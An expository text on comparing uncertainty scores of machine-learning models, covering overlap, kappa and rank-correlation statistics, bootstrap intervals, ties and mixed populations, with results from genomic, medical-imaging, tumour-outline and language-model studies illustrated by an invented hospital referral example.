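For the ten X-rays, J is 1/5, or 0.20. Ecologists use the same ratio to compare where two species occur, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* tests it against the value expected if the species occurred independently. The overlap between uncertainty scores also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance.

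Suppose each list holds a fraction k of N cases, chosen at random. A case is on both lists with probability k², so the lists share about k²N cases. Together they contain kN + kN − k²N different cases. Dividing the first number by the second gives

J_chance = k² / (2k − k²) = k / (2 − k)

For large test sets, the chance level is very close to 0.053 for the top 10%, 0.111 for the top 20% and 0.176 for the top 30%.

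Jaccard values also look lower than many readers expect, because the union counts every unshared case on both lists. For lists of equal length, the share of each list that also appears on the other is

s = 2J / (1 + J)

A Jaccard similarity of 0.50 therefore means that two thirds of the cases in each list are also in the other. If J is at its chance level, s equals k.

Figures in *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) show why both calculations help. The paper compared uncertainty scores for a language model on a set of science questions. One score grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured the entropy over the groups. Another asked the model whether its own answer was true. The Jaccard similarity between these two scores' lists was 0.080 for the top 10% of questions, 0.159 for the top 20% and 0.229 for the top 30%. Much of this rise occurs because longer lists share more questions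 by chance. The lists had 15%, 27% and 37% of their questions in common, compared with 10%, 20% and 30% expected by chance, so they were only slightly more alike than random lists at every length.

Correlation and overlap can rank the same scores in opposite orders. *RADMI* (Stevens, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) compared several scores with the entropy of an ensemble of 30 networks that labelled rock layers in seismic images, pixel by pixel. The softmax entropy of a single network had a Spearman correlation of 0.23 with the ensemble's entropy and an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 over several thresholds. A count of how often each pixel's predicted class had changed during training had a higher correlation, 0.51, but a lower average Jaccard similarity, 0.23.

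They also report a Pearson correlation of 0.61 and a cosine similarity of 0.93 between the single network's softmax entropy and the ensemble's. Cosine similarity is a poor measure of agreement for scores like these because it doesn't subtract each score's average. Two unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75.

### Comparing referral decisions

A referral threshold turns each score into a yes-or-no decision. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists two common measures of how much such decisions differ: the share of cases on which they disagree, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If each score refers its top three X-rays from the table, the decisions match on six of the ten: both refer X-ray 2, and neither refers 4, 6, 8, 9 or 10. But most of that agreement would arise anyway, because both scores leave most cases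 alone. Kappa is

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

where p_obs is the observed share of matching decisions and p_exp is the share expected if the decisions were independent. Here p_exp = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so κ = (0.60 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.05.

If both scores are used to refer the same fraction k of cases, and a share s of the cases on each list is also on the other, then κ = (s − k)/(1 − k). Kappa is 0 when the lists overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical.

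Suppose one decision-maker copies another's decision with probability p and otherwise decides at random, with the same overall rate of each answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that kappa then equals p. The paper studies whether two classifiers are right and wrong on the same images, but the proof applies to any pair of decisions. At equal referral rates, a kappa of 0.4 is what the hospital would see if the second score copied 40% of the first score's decisions and made the rest at random.

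This interpretation fails when the referral rates differ. Suppose the softmax threshold refers 10% of X-rays and the distance threshold refers 30%, including every X-ray in the softmax group. The overlap is as large as these rates allow, but p_obs is 0.80 and p_exp is 0.66, so kappa is only 0.41. If one score refers nothing and the other refers some cases, kappa is always 0. The hospital can compute kappa at equal referral rates to compare the scores, and again at its planned thresholds to compare the decisions.

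### Putting intervals around the results

Two unrelated scores would produce a rho of 0.48 or more on ten cases roughly one time in twelve. Every agreement figure therefore needs an interval, and the bootstrap gives one for any of these statistics:

1. Draw as many cases as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the scores of each drawn case together, and recompute every statistic. If the rule is "refer the top 20%", find the new top 20%. If the threshold is a fixed number, leave it alone.
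3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap also avoids formulas that may be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used sampling to find intervals for kappa because later work had shown that Cohen's original approximation was faulty.

To compare two agreement figures, the hospital should compute both on the same draws and take the difference each time. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) did this for several decision rules, with 10,000 draws. Its intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test cases, not from a new training run or a later change to the service, and they aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons. Five scores make ten pairs, so the highest and lowest of the ten correlations will tend to be partly due to luck. Saran and colleagues repeated their comparisons with five random seeds, which shows some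 of the variation from training.

The draws should also keep grouped data together. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of detecting false statements in medical text, drew whole sections of text for its agreement figures because the researchers had selected the data by section. If some of the hospital's patients have several X-rays, the hospital should draw patients rather than individual X-rays. Otherwise, five near-identical images would count as five independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

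As a rough guide, a rho of 0.50 has an interval of about 0.33 to 0.64 with 100 independent cases and 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000. Estimating kappa precisely also takes a large sample. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases. The bootstrap also gave kappa values that were too low when there were few cases and the classifiers were almost always right, because kappa is zero in any draw where one classifier makes no errors. A referral rate of 1% could cause the same problem.

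Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, found that Spearman's rho was unstable on small test sets and became stable beyond about 1,000 cases. They used rho to compare uncertainty scores with the size of the model's errors, and they advise against using it to judge the scores. Two predictions with the same uncertainty can have very different errors by chance. That problem doesn't arise when rho compares two uncertainty scores, but the result can still be unstable on a small test set.

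### Tied and saturated scores

A score is saturated when many cases share its highest or lowest possible value. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between two logits passes roughly 17. Saving results to three decimals can cause ties much earlier, because every confidence above 0.9995 becomes 1.000. In the table of ten X-rays, recording every softmax uncertainty below 0.05 as zero would lower rho from 0.48 to 0.36, even though the network and images would be the same. With two classes, the hospital can avoid this by saving the gap between the logits, which ranks cases in the same order without this rounding.

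Other scores have ties by design. The variation ratio of five networks choosing between two classes can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Suppose the five agree on 900 of 1,000 X-rays. A list of the 200 most uncertain must then include 100 of those 900, and software often takes whichever come first in the file. If a second score also has many ties, both lists may fill up with the same images from the start of the file, which would inflate the overlap. The hospital can break ties at random many times and average the results, or move the cutoff to a point where the score changes.

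The rank statistics also need a rule for ties. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues define a case's rank as one plus the number of cases with lower values, which gives all tied cases the lowest rank in their group. Statistical software usually gives them their average rank instead. For Kendall's tau, a common version called tau-b uses

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_a)(C + D + T_b))

where T_a counts the pairs tied only on the first score and T_b those tied only on the second. Two programs that handle ties differently can report different correlations for the same data.

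### Mixing different groups of cases

A correlation can also come from the mix of patients in the test set. Suppose the hospital tests its two scores on four X-rays of adults and four of children, and the network's training data included no X-rays of children.

| Group | Ranks by softmax uncertainty | Ranks by distance, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| Adults | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |

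Among the children, the differences between ranks are 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The adults have the same differences, so their ρ is also 0. For all eight X-rays together, the squares add up to 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76. This correlation comes entirely from the children's images ranking as more uncertain than the adults' on both scores.

The correlation ρ depends on the proportion of each group in the test set. If a large test set contains a fraction q of children, every child ranks above every adult on both scores, and the scores are unrelated within each group, then ρ = 3q(1 − q). This gives 0.75 with equal numbers of children and adults, 0.27 with 10% children, and 0.06 with 2%. A researcher who builds a test set from equal parts of familiar and unfamiliar images could therefore report strong agreement between two scores that would look almost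 unrelated in the hospital's daily work, if unfamiliar images are rare there.

The figure of 0.75 correctly shows that both scores can tell children from adults, which may be just what the hospital wants from a detector of unfamiliar inputs. But it doesn't show that the hospital would refer the same adults whichever score it used. Mixing groups can also hide agreement. If children's images had larger distances but lower softmax uncertainty than adults', the two scores could appear unrelated overall even if they agreed well within each group.

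Easy and hard cases produce the same effect, as X-rays 8, 9 and 10 did in the first table. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, measured rank correlations between scores on skin images pooled from 18 sources. Images from one hospital had the highest average entropy under every method, and such differences between sources raise the overall correlations. The effect of source is probably modest here, since it explained only about 1% to 3% of the variation in entropy that remained after allowing for the diagnosis and how doctors had confirmed it. But how doctors had confirmed the diagnosis was the strongest predictor of entropy. Biopsied lesions, which a doctor had found suspicious, tended to have higher entropy than the rest. Correlations within the biopsied group would show how well the scores agree on the harder cases.

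Answer length can have a similar effect in language models. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response predicted unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.75 for one model. When the researchers divided the responses into five groups by length, the average AUROC within groups was only 0.54 to 0.57. Length also had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a score based on the model's internal attention weights, perhaps because that score adds up a contribution from each token. Any two scores that grow with length tend to agree on a test set that mixes short and long answers.

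Computing agreement within each group as well as overall solves this problem. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a study of language models that mark students' answers, calculated correlations separately for each question, model and way of generating responses, then averaged them. It also checked how much the correlations varied between groups, since an average of 0.5 could come from correlations of 0.9 in some groups and 0.1 in others.

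### What to report

A report on agreement should name the statistic and the way it handles ties, describe the population, and give the number of cases and the interval. For overlap, it also needs the length of the lists and the chance level. The hospital's report might read:

> Two uncertainty scores for the same network, Mahalanobis distance and one minus softmax confidence, had a Spearman's rho of 0.48 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.50) on 8,000 X-rays of adults. The X-rays came from the two machines that supplied the training data, with one X-ray per patient. Of these, 560 were among the 1,600 most uncertain under both scores (520 to 600), compared with 320 expected by chance. Among the 400 X-rays with wrong labels, rho was 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20).

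The wrong outputs need their own agreement figure because referral is supposed to catch them, and they barely affect the overall correlation when the network is right 95% of the time. Saran and colleagues report agreement separately for cases that both methods classified correctly, but the hospital needs the same figure for the errors to make a safety argument.

Measuring the correlation among errors requires a much larger test set than measuring the overall correlation. A typical week of 1,000 X-rays includes only 50 errors, and with 50 cases, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.28. Narrowing that to about 0.1 either side takes around 400 errors, or eight weeks of X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. Even then, a correlation of 0.10 among the errors could mean that each score catches mistakes the other misses, or that both leave many of the same mistakes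 below the threshold. To find out which, the hospital has to count the mistakes that only one score catches and those that both miss.

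## What has been measured in image, medical and genomic models

In published measurements on real models, the same two methods can agree closely on one task and hardly at all on another. The most detailed figures here come from genomics, where Saran and colleagues compared three methods on three tasks. In the first, a network reads a simulated stretch of DNA, 150 letters long, and predicts which of six proteins binds to it. The second is similar but uses real RNA and three proteins. In the third, a network uses gene activity to assign each bone-marrow cell to one of four types.

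The three methods were Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and a Bayesian neural network. The Bayesian network stores a mean and a spread for every weight instead of a single number, and it draws new weights on each run, so its predictions for the same input vary. Each method's uncertainty score was the standard deviation of a class's probability, calculated over 100 runs for dropout and the Bayesian network and over the ten members for the ensemble.

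This is an extra-copies comparison, and each of its five random seeds changed both the starting weights and the split between training and test data. Every method reached an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.96 on clean simulated DNA and about 0.99 on the balanced cell data. The Bayesian network was harder to train than the others. On balanced RNA data in which a sequence could bind several proteins at once, its accuracy was 0.65 with one seed and 0.92 to 0.95 with the other four. Leaving out the seed with 0.65 accuracy raised the network's median Kendall's tau with the other methods from 0.47–0.51 to 0.51–0.54, so one poorly trained model caused a little of the apparent disagreement between scores.

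### Agreement on sequences

On the simulated DNA and on RNA sequences with a single label, the median tau for each pair of methods was between 0.51 and 0.78. This means two methods put a randomly chosen pair of sequences in the same order about 76% to 89% of the time.

A useful baseline for these values is how well a method reproduces its own ranking. On the RNA data, the ranking from five of the ten ensemble members had a tau of 0.90 with the ranking from all ten. For dropout, 50 of the 100 runs gave a tau of 0.91 with the full set, but five runs gave only 0.78. These figures overstate how well independent sets would agree, because each smaller set is part of the larger one. A tau of 0.78 between two different methods is therefore quite high. If the hospital used only five dropout runs per X-ray, some of the disagreement between dropout and its other scores would be sampling noise.

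On clean simulated DNA, the three pairs of methods shared 71 to 80 of their 100 most uncertain test cases in each class. On single-label RNA, the pairs that included the Bayesian network shared 77 to 85, which looks like slightly better agreement.

But the RNA test set was smaller, with 574 sequences, or roughly 190 per protein. If each list of 100 came from one protein's sequences, as the description suggests, two random lists would share about 52. The simulated test set had 300 sequences per protein, so two random lists would share about 33. Correcting the observed overlaps for chance gives a kappa of about 0.57 to 0.70 for the simulated DNA and 0.52 to 0.69 for the RNA, so the methods agreed about equally well on both tasks.

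### Disagreement on cells

On the balanced cell data, dropout's ranking had a median tau of 0.12 with the Bayesian network's and −0.12 with the ensemble's. The Bayesian network's and the ensemble's rankings were positively correlated. When the training data contained unequal numbers of each cell type, dropout's correlations with the two rose to 0.30 and 0.41, respectively.

Saran and colleagues attribute this to the size of dropout's uncertainty scores. Dropout gave every cell a high score, with a median standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.22, although its averaged prediction was right 99% of the time. A likely cause is that the cell classifier had only ten units in each layer. At a dropout rate of 0.3, a typical run switches off about three of them, which is a large change to the network.

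The dropout settings had an even larger effect on the DNA task. One set of trained networks had a median score of about 0.00002 with a dropout rate of 0.25 in the last layer only. The median rose to 0.0035 with dropout in all layers, and to 0.16 with the rate raised to 0.5. Accuracy stayed between 0.944 and 0.950. A referral threshold chosen under one of these settings would be meaningless under another, so the hospital would need to record the dropout rate and which layers used dropout along with the score.

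Someone who saw only the correlations on the cell data would probably distrust dropout, since it was the odd one out, but the errors suggest a different conclusion. Saran and colleagues looked at the tenth of the balanced test cells that each method ranked as most uncertain:

| Method | Errors among its most uncertain tenth | Errors among all test cells | Share of its errors that referring this tenth would catch |
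|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 11% | 1.2% | about 9 in 10 |
| Dropout | 6% | 1% | about 6 in 10 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.6% | 1.1% | about 1 in 20 |

The last column follows from the other two. Referring cells at random would catch one error in ten, so the ensemble's score did worse than chance. Activated CD4+ T cells made up 93% of its most uncertain cells, so the score mostly separated that type from the others. The ensemble's members often disagreed about cells that they all classified correctly, and their average confidence was only 0.75, although their accuracy was 0.99.

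Dropout and the Bayesian network were both good at finding errors, although the tau between them was only 0.12. The ensemble agreed more closely with the Bayesian network than dropout did, but it was useless for finding errors. There were only about 40 errors per seed, but the difference is too large to be explained by the small sample. Most of the 3,600 test cells were easy, so the overall tau depended largely on how each method happened to order cells that no one would need to refer.

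The largest disagreement was over erythroblasts, the precursors of red blood cells, which were rare in the training data. In three of the five seeds, the Bayesian network's 100 most uncertain erythroblasts included none of the ensemble's 100. The test set contained about 900 erythroblasts, so two random lists of 100 would have shared about 11.

Saran and colleagues attribute this to the standard deviation as a score, not to a disagreement about which cells are uncertain. They point out that the Bayesian network's uncertain cells lie on the border between two cell types, where the errors are, while the ensemble's are spread across one whole type. This explanation doesn't help someone setting a referral rule, because the rule would use the standard deviation and would send the expert an entirely different set of cells depending on the model. The explanation also relies on a map of the cells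 from the balanced setting, whereas the non-overlapping lists come from the imbalanced one.

### Agreement when something is known to be wrong

Saran and colleagues also deliberately damaged the training data to see whether the scores would respond. In the simulated DNA, they swapped half the labels between two of the six proteins, JUN and MEF2A, so that the networks could no longer learn to tell them apart. The best achievable accuracy on clean test data was then (4 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or 0.83. The networks reached 0.77 to 0.80, except for one Bayesian network, which reached 0.67.

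All three scores rose much more for the two damaged classes than for the others:

| Method | Rise in median score, swapped classes | Rise in median score, other four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | about 90-fold | about 9-fold |
| Dropout | about 70-fold | about 3-fold |
| Deep ensemble | about 30-fold | about 12-fold |

The scores for the untouched classes probably rose because all six classes share the network's earlier layers, and bad labels for two of them change what those layers learn. The ranking of the methods in this table changes when each sequence is scored by the probability of its predicted class, so Saran and colleagues do not name a best method.

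The methods therefore agreed that JUN and MEF2A were the problem, but agreed much less about individual sequences. For these two classes, the overlap between the lists of 100 fell from 71–80 to 42–58, where chance would give about 33. This low overlap isn't necessarily bad, because if half the labels in a class are wrong at random, its sequences are all about equally ambiguous and there may be no correct order to find. Similarly, two scores at the hospital could both flag a group of smudged X-rays but disagree about which smudge was worst.

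Reducing the data for one class produced a different pattern. When Saran and colleagues cut the number of erythroblasts in the training set from 2,673 to 587, the Bayesian network's median score for cells it classified as erythroblasts rose almost 50-fold. The ensemble's score roughly doubled, and dropout's did not change. In the RNA data, they created an imbalance by adding sequences for two proteins but not for the third, QKI. The ensemble became more confident about all three proteins, whereas the Bayesian network and dropout became less certain when they predicted QKI.

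The three methods agreed more on inputs that differed from all the training data. Saran and colleagues applied the networks trained on human RNA to eight coronavirus genomes. The probability that a viral sequence got a higher uncertainty score than a human one was 0.87 for the Bayesian network, 0.84 for the ensemble and 0.89 for dropout. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the human sequences, the methods flagged 35%, 26% and 41% of the viral ones. No one knows the correct labels for the viral sequences, so these results measure only how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs.

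Random label errors are a source of aleatoric uncertainty, so the label swap should mainly have raised the average entropy of a model's runs. But mutual information, which researchers usually interpret as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, rose about as much as the standard deviation did. Saran and colleagues think the networks were fitting the wrong labels, which would make their predictions vary more between runs.

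### Two parts of the same entropy

The hospital could split the predictive entropy into average member entropy and mutual information to decide whether a patient needs a radiologist or a different test, but only if the two measures are high for different patients.

Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two parts of the predictive entropy for twelve methods that produce a range of predictions for each image, including dropout and deep ensembles. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Another formula for splitting the uncertainty gave similar results. Adding corrupted images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty, did not lower the correlations much.

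They count this as a failure because the epistemic and aleatoric parts are supposed to carry different information. If both are high on the same images and low on the same images, a user who knows one learns almost nothing more from the other.

The two estimates may be correlated partly because the two kinds of uncertainty really do occur together. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network trains on fewer of them, and some correlation is unavoidable. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement among human labellers as the true aleatoric uncertainty of each image and correlated it with each method's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, well below the correlations between the methods' aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

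Those figures probably understate how well the estimates track unavoidable uncertainty. Many images have identical human votes, and these ties keep the correlation below one even for a perfect estimate. The votes also measure ambiguity only roughly, because each image had only a handful of labellers. Still, measurement error would have to be very large to reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to 0.45.

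The formulas themselves can produce a correlation like this. Suppose two networks classify an X-ray into two classes, and their logit gaps (the difference between the two raw scores) are z − s and z + s. If s is small, the networks' probabilities differ from the value p at the midpoint by about p(1 − p)s. To a good approximation, the mutual information is then

½ p(1 − p)s²

Average member entropy also increases with p(1 − p). If the networks' logit gaps differ by the same amount on every image, the two parts rank the images in the same order.

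For example, let s = 1. An X-ray with z = 0 gets probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, with an average member entropy of 0.58 and mutual information of 0.11. An X-ray with z = 4 gets 0.95 and 0.99, with an average member entropy of 0.12 and mutual information of 0.009. The logits are equally far apart in both cases, but the mutual information of the ambiguous image is about twelve times as high. Average member entropy and mutual information can rank images differently only if the spread of the logits varies enough from image to image to outweigh this effect. The spread was large enough in X-ray B from the earlier example, where the networks gave confident and opposite answers.

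Choosing a statistic by its name also made one method worse at detecting corrupted images. The method with the lowest correlation between its parts was the "shallow ensemble", one network with several output layers. It was also the best of the twelve at this task, but only with its best-performing statistic. When Mucsányi and colleagues used the statistics that theory recommends, it did no better than a plain network.

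### When a low correlation is good news

The Mahalanobis score and a plain network's score have a rank correlation of only 0.15, but a low correlation alone does not show that a score is useful. A random number assigned to each image would have a correlation of about zero with every other score, and it would not help the hospital.

Mucsányi and colleagues consider the pair promising because each score also had some success at its intended task. The Mahalanobis score detected corrupted photographs best and was uncorrelated with human disagreement, as a purely epistemic score should be. The plain network's score tracked human disagreement about as well as almost any other method, with nearly all correlations between 0.37 and 0.46. The researchers suspect the two scores differ because they measure uncertainty in different parts of the network, whereas both parts of the predictive entropy come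 from the same logits.

The Mahalanobis score outperformed the other measures only at the strength of corruption used to fit it. The hospital would have to collect X-rays with metal rods to fit the score before relying on it to find them. The score could still miss other kinds of unfamiliar images.

The results also depend on the data. In nine of the thirteen tasks that Mucsányi and colleagues tested, the rankings of the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. The high correlation between the two parts of the entropy appeared on both datasets. However, both are large for their purpose, and Mucsányi and colleagues note that networks trained on little data may behave differently, so a hospital with a few thousand X-rays should measure the correlation itself.

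### Eight statistics for one tumour outline

Before radiotherapy for cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, a doctor outlines the tumour on the patient's scans. In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024) trained networks to draw this outline using scans of 224 patients, then tested them on 67 patients from another hospital. An uncertainty score was meant to show which outlines a doctor should check.

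The quality of a network's outline was measured by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume it shares with the doctor's outline, divided by the sum of the two volumes. The coefficient is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The networks averaged 0.72, and earlier work had found an average of 0.61 between different doctors.

Sahlsten and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks, and a version that left dropout on and ran each network 60 times. They computed eight uncertainty statistics for each scan from the same predictions. Some were entropies over every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of the scan. Others averaged the entropy over only the voxels the networks marked as tumour. Another was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted tumour volumes divided by their mean. If the volumes averaged 10 cubic centimetres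 with a standard deviation of 2, it would be 0.2.

The correlations below are between certainty (the negative of the uncertainty statistic) and the Dice coefficient, so a useful statistic should have a high positive value:

| Statistic | Dropout ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in tumour volume | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predictive entropy, predicted tumour only | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average member entropy, predicted tumour only | −0.04 | 0.47 |
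| Predictive entropy, whole scan | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| Average member entropy, whole scan | −0.36 | −0.39 |

The networks' outlines were better on the scans that the whole-scan entropies ranked as more uncertain. The second and fourth rows use the same formula for predictive entropy, but restricting it to the predicted tumour changed the correlation for the dropout ensemble from −0.26 to 0.70. Tumour size is a likely reason. The networks were least certain along the edge of the outline, and a large tumour has more edge, which raises the total for the scan. Large tumours also tend to get higher Dice coefficients, because an error of a few millimetres matters less.

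The choice of statistic mattered far more than the choice between dropout and a plain ensemble. If a doctor first checked the scans ranked most uncertain by variation in volume, the remaining scans had an average Dice coefficient of 0.78 over a range of referral rates with either ensemble. Ranking by the average member entropy of the whole scan gave 0.68 and 0.67 for the two ensembles, worse than the roughly 0.72 expected from checking scans at random. Sahlsten and colleagues write that nearly all the statistics generally improved the results during referral, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

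Even the best statistic missed many poor outlines. Sahlsten and colleagues used the training data to set a threshold for each statistic, at the level that corresponded to a Dice coefficient of 0.61. They report that the variation in volume correctly classified 86.6% of the test scans as good or poor. The published percentages imply that 12 of the 67 outlines were below 0.61. The variation in volume flagged five scans, including four of those 12, and missed the other eight. A rule that never flagged anything would have classified 55 of the 67 correctly, or 82.1%.

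For the dropout ensemble, the average member entropy of the predicted tumour had a much lower percentage of correct classifications, 58.2%. But it flagged 34 scans and caught nine of the 12 poor outlines, while 34 random scans would have included about six. The choice between the two measures depends on how much worse it is to miss a poor outline than to check a scan unnecessarily, and the percentage of correct classifications gives both errors equal weight.

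These are correlations between a statistic and the quality of the outlines, not between two statistics. However, they limit how far two statistics can agree. If two scores have Pearson correlations of a and b with the same third quantity, the correlation between them can be at most

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For the deep ensemble, the variation in volume has a = 0.720 and the average member entropy of the whole scan has b = −0.388. The correlation between these two measures can therefore be no higher than 0.36 and could well be negative, even though both come from the same five networks. The hospital could use this calculation when a published study gives only each measure's correlation with accuracy.

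The choice of statistics can also change a study's overall conclusion. An earlier version of the same work, *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning* (Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues, 2023), left out the whole-scan entropies and concluded that many of the statistics were about equally useful.

### Which pairs tend to agree

In these studies, two statistics that measure the spread of the same set of predictions usually agree most closely. On the genomic tasks, the standard deviation and mutual information had a tau of at least 0.85 under every method. Predictive entropy ranked sequences much as the standard deviation did, but on the cell data their agreement varied by method, with a tau of 0.40 for dropout, 0.69 for the ensemble and 0.92 for the Bayesian network.

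Scores from separately trained models agreed moderately well on the sequence tasks, but a single badly scaled method removed the agreement on cells. A distance-based score agreed weakly with one based on class probabilities. In the seismic images that Stevens and colleagues studied, a single network's entropy also agreed weakly with that of a large ensemble.

The table below gives some correlations as tau and others as rho. As a rough guide, taus of 0.51 and 0.78 correspond to rhos of about 0.70 and 0.94. "One ensemble" includes repeated runs of a single dropout or Bayesian network.

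| Study | Task | Sense of "same model" | Pair of scores | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saran and colleagues | Simulated DNA and single-label RNA | Extra copies | Dropout, Bayesian network and ensemble, in pairs | Kendall's tau, median | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Saran and colleagues | Cell types, balanced | Extra copies | Dropout and Bayesian network | Kendall's tau, median | 0.12 |
| Saran and colleagues | Cell types, balanced | Extra copies | Dropout and ensemble | Kendall's tau, median | −0.12 |
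| Saran and colleagues | DNA, RNA and cell types | One ensemble | Standard deviation and mutual information | Kendall's tau, mean | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Saran and colleagues | Cell types | One ensemble | Standard deviation and predictive entropy | Kendall's tau, mean | 0.40 (dropout) to 0.92 (Bayesian network) |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | Photographs (ImageNet) | One ensemble | Average member entropy and mutual information | Rank correlation | 0.78 to 0.99 |
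| Mucsányi and colleagues | Photographs (ImageNet) | Extra copies | Mahalanobis score and plain network's score | Rank correlation | 0.15 |
| Stevens and colleagues | Rock layers in seismic images | Extra copies | One network's entropy and entropy of 30 networks | Spearman's rho | 0.23 |
| Sahlsten and colleagues | Throat tumour outlines | One ensemble | Variation in volume and whole-scan average member entropy | Pearson correlation | At most 0.36 (calculated above) |

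## What has been measured in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. An answer therefore has many softmax confidences instead of one, and the same answer can usually be worded in several ways. Researchers have developed scores for text to deal with both problems. Nearly all of these scores come from a single trained model because, as Chen and colleagues note, training and running several copies of a modern language model costs more than most users can afford. Language models are the strictest test of whether scores agree, since different training runs can't explain a disagreement between scores from the same model.

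Suppose the invented hospital also runs a language model that answers doctors' questions about patients' records. A doctor asks what year a patient received her pacemaker.

### Five scores for a written answer

Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. For a question x and an answer y made up of tokens y_1 to y_T,

P(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

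The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the product of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each also give about 0.36, even though each is more probable than any of the three. Many versions of the score therefore divide the logarithm by the number of tokens, which gives the longer answer a much lower uncertainty score.

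*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a translation model may give a word a low probability because it is dividing its probability among several acceptable words. A low probability therefore doesn't always indicate doubt about the facts.

Semantic entropy deals with differences in wording. The model answers the question several times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other. The score is the entropy over the groups:

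U = −Σ_i p(C_i) ln p(C_i)

Here p(C_i) is the combined probability of the answers in group i. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in the group can replace p(C_i). Suppose the model gives five differently worded answers, four meaning 2019 and one meaning 2016. The semantic entropy is then 0.50, whereas the entropy over exact wordings is 1.61.

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) warns that semantic entropy discriminates less well for newer models, which tend to write longer answers. One likely reason is that two long answers rarely imply each other completely, so nearly every answer ends up in its own group, whatever the question.

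A similarity graph avoids strict groups by giving each pair of sampled answers a similarity between 0 and 1. Let W be the matrix of these similarities and D a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row. The graph score uses the eigenvalues λ_k of the matrix L:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

If answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the graph score U is the number of distinct meanings. Even in this simple case, the graph score and semantic entropy can rank two questions differently by uncertainty. Suppose ten answers to one question split 5–5 between two meanings, and ten answers to another split 8–1–1 among three. The graph score is higher for the second question (3 versus 2), but semantic entropy is higher for the first (0.69 versus 0.64).

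The P(true) score comes from asking the model in a follow-up prompt whether its own answer is true, then subtracting the probability of the token "True" from one. Stated confidence comes from asking the model to write a number or a phrase such as "fairly certain". Stated confidence needs only the text of the reply, so it works with models whose probabilities are hidden from the user.

Some of these scores, such as semantic entropy, describe the question, while others, such as sequence probability and P(true), describe a single answer. If four of the five sampled answers give 2019 and one gives 2016, the semantic entropy is 0.50 whichever answer the doctor receives, but sequence probability and P(true) would normally differ between the two answers. Some of the disagreement between scores for text therefore arises because they measure the uncertainty of different things.

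### Three scores on the same science questions

Chen and colleagues found the low overlap mentioned earlier by comparing semantic entropy with P(true) on science questions. The table adds the graph score. All three scores come from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answering questions from the QASC dataset. The percentages are the share of each list that also appears on the other.

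| Pair of scores | Jaccard similarity, top 10% | Shared questions, top 10% | Shared questions, top 20% | Shared questions, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and graph score | 0.134 | 24% | 28% | 42% |
| Semantic entropy and P(true) | 0.080 | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| Graph score and P(true) | 0.224 | 37% | 48% | 58% |
| Expected by chance | 0.053 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

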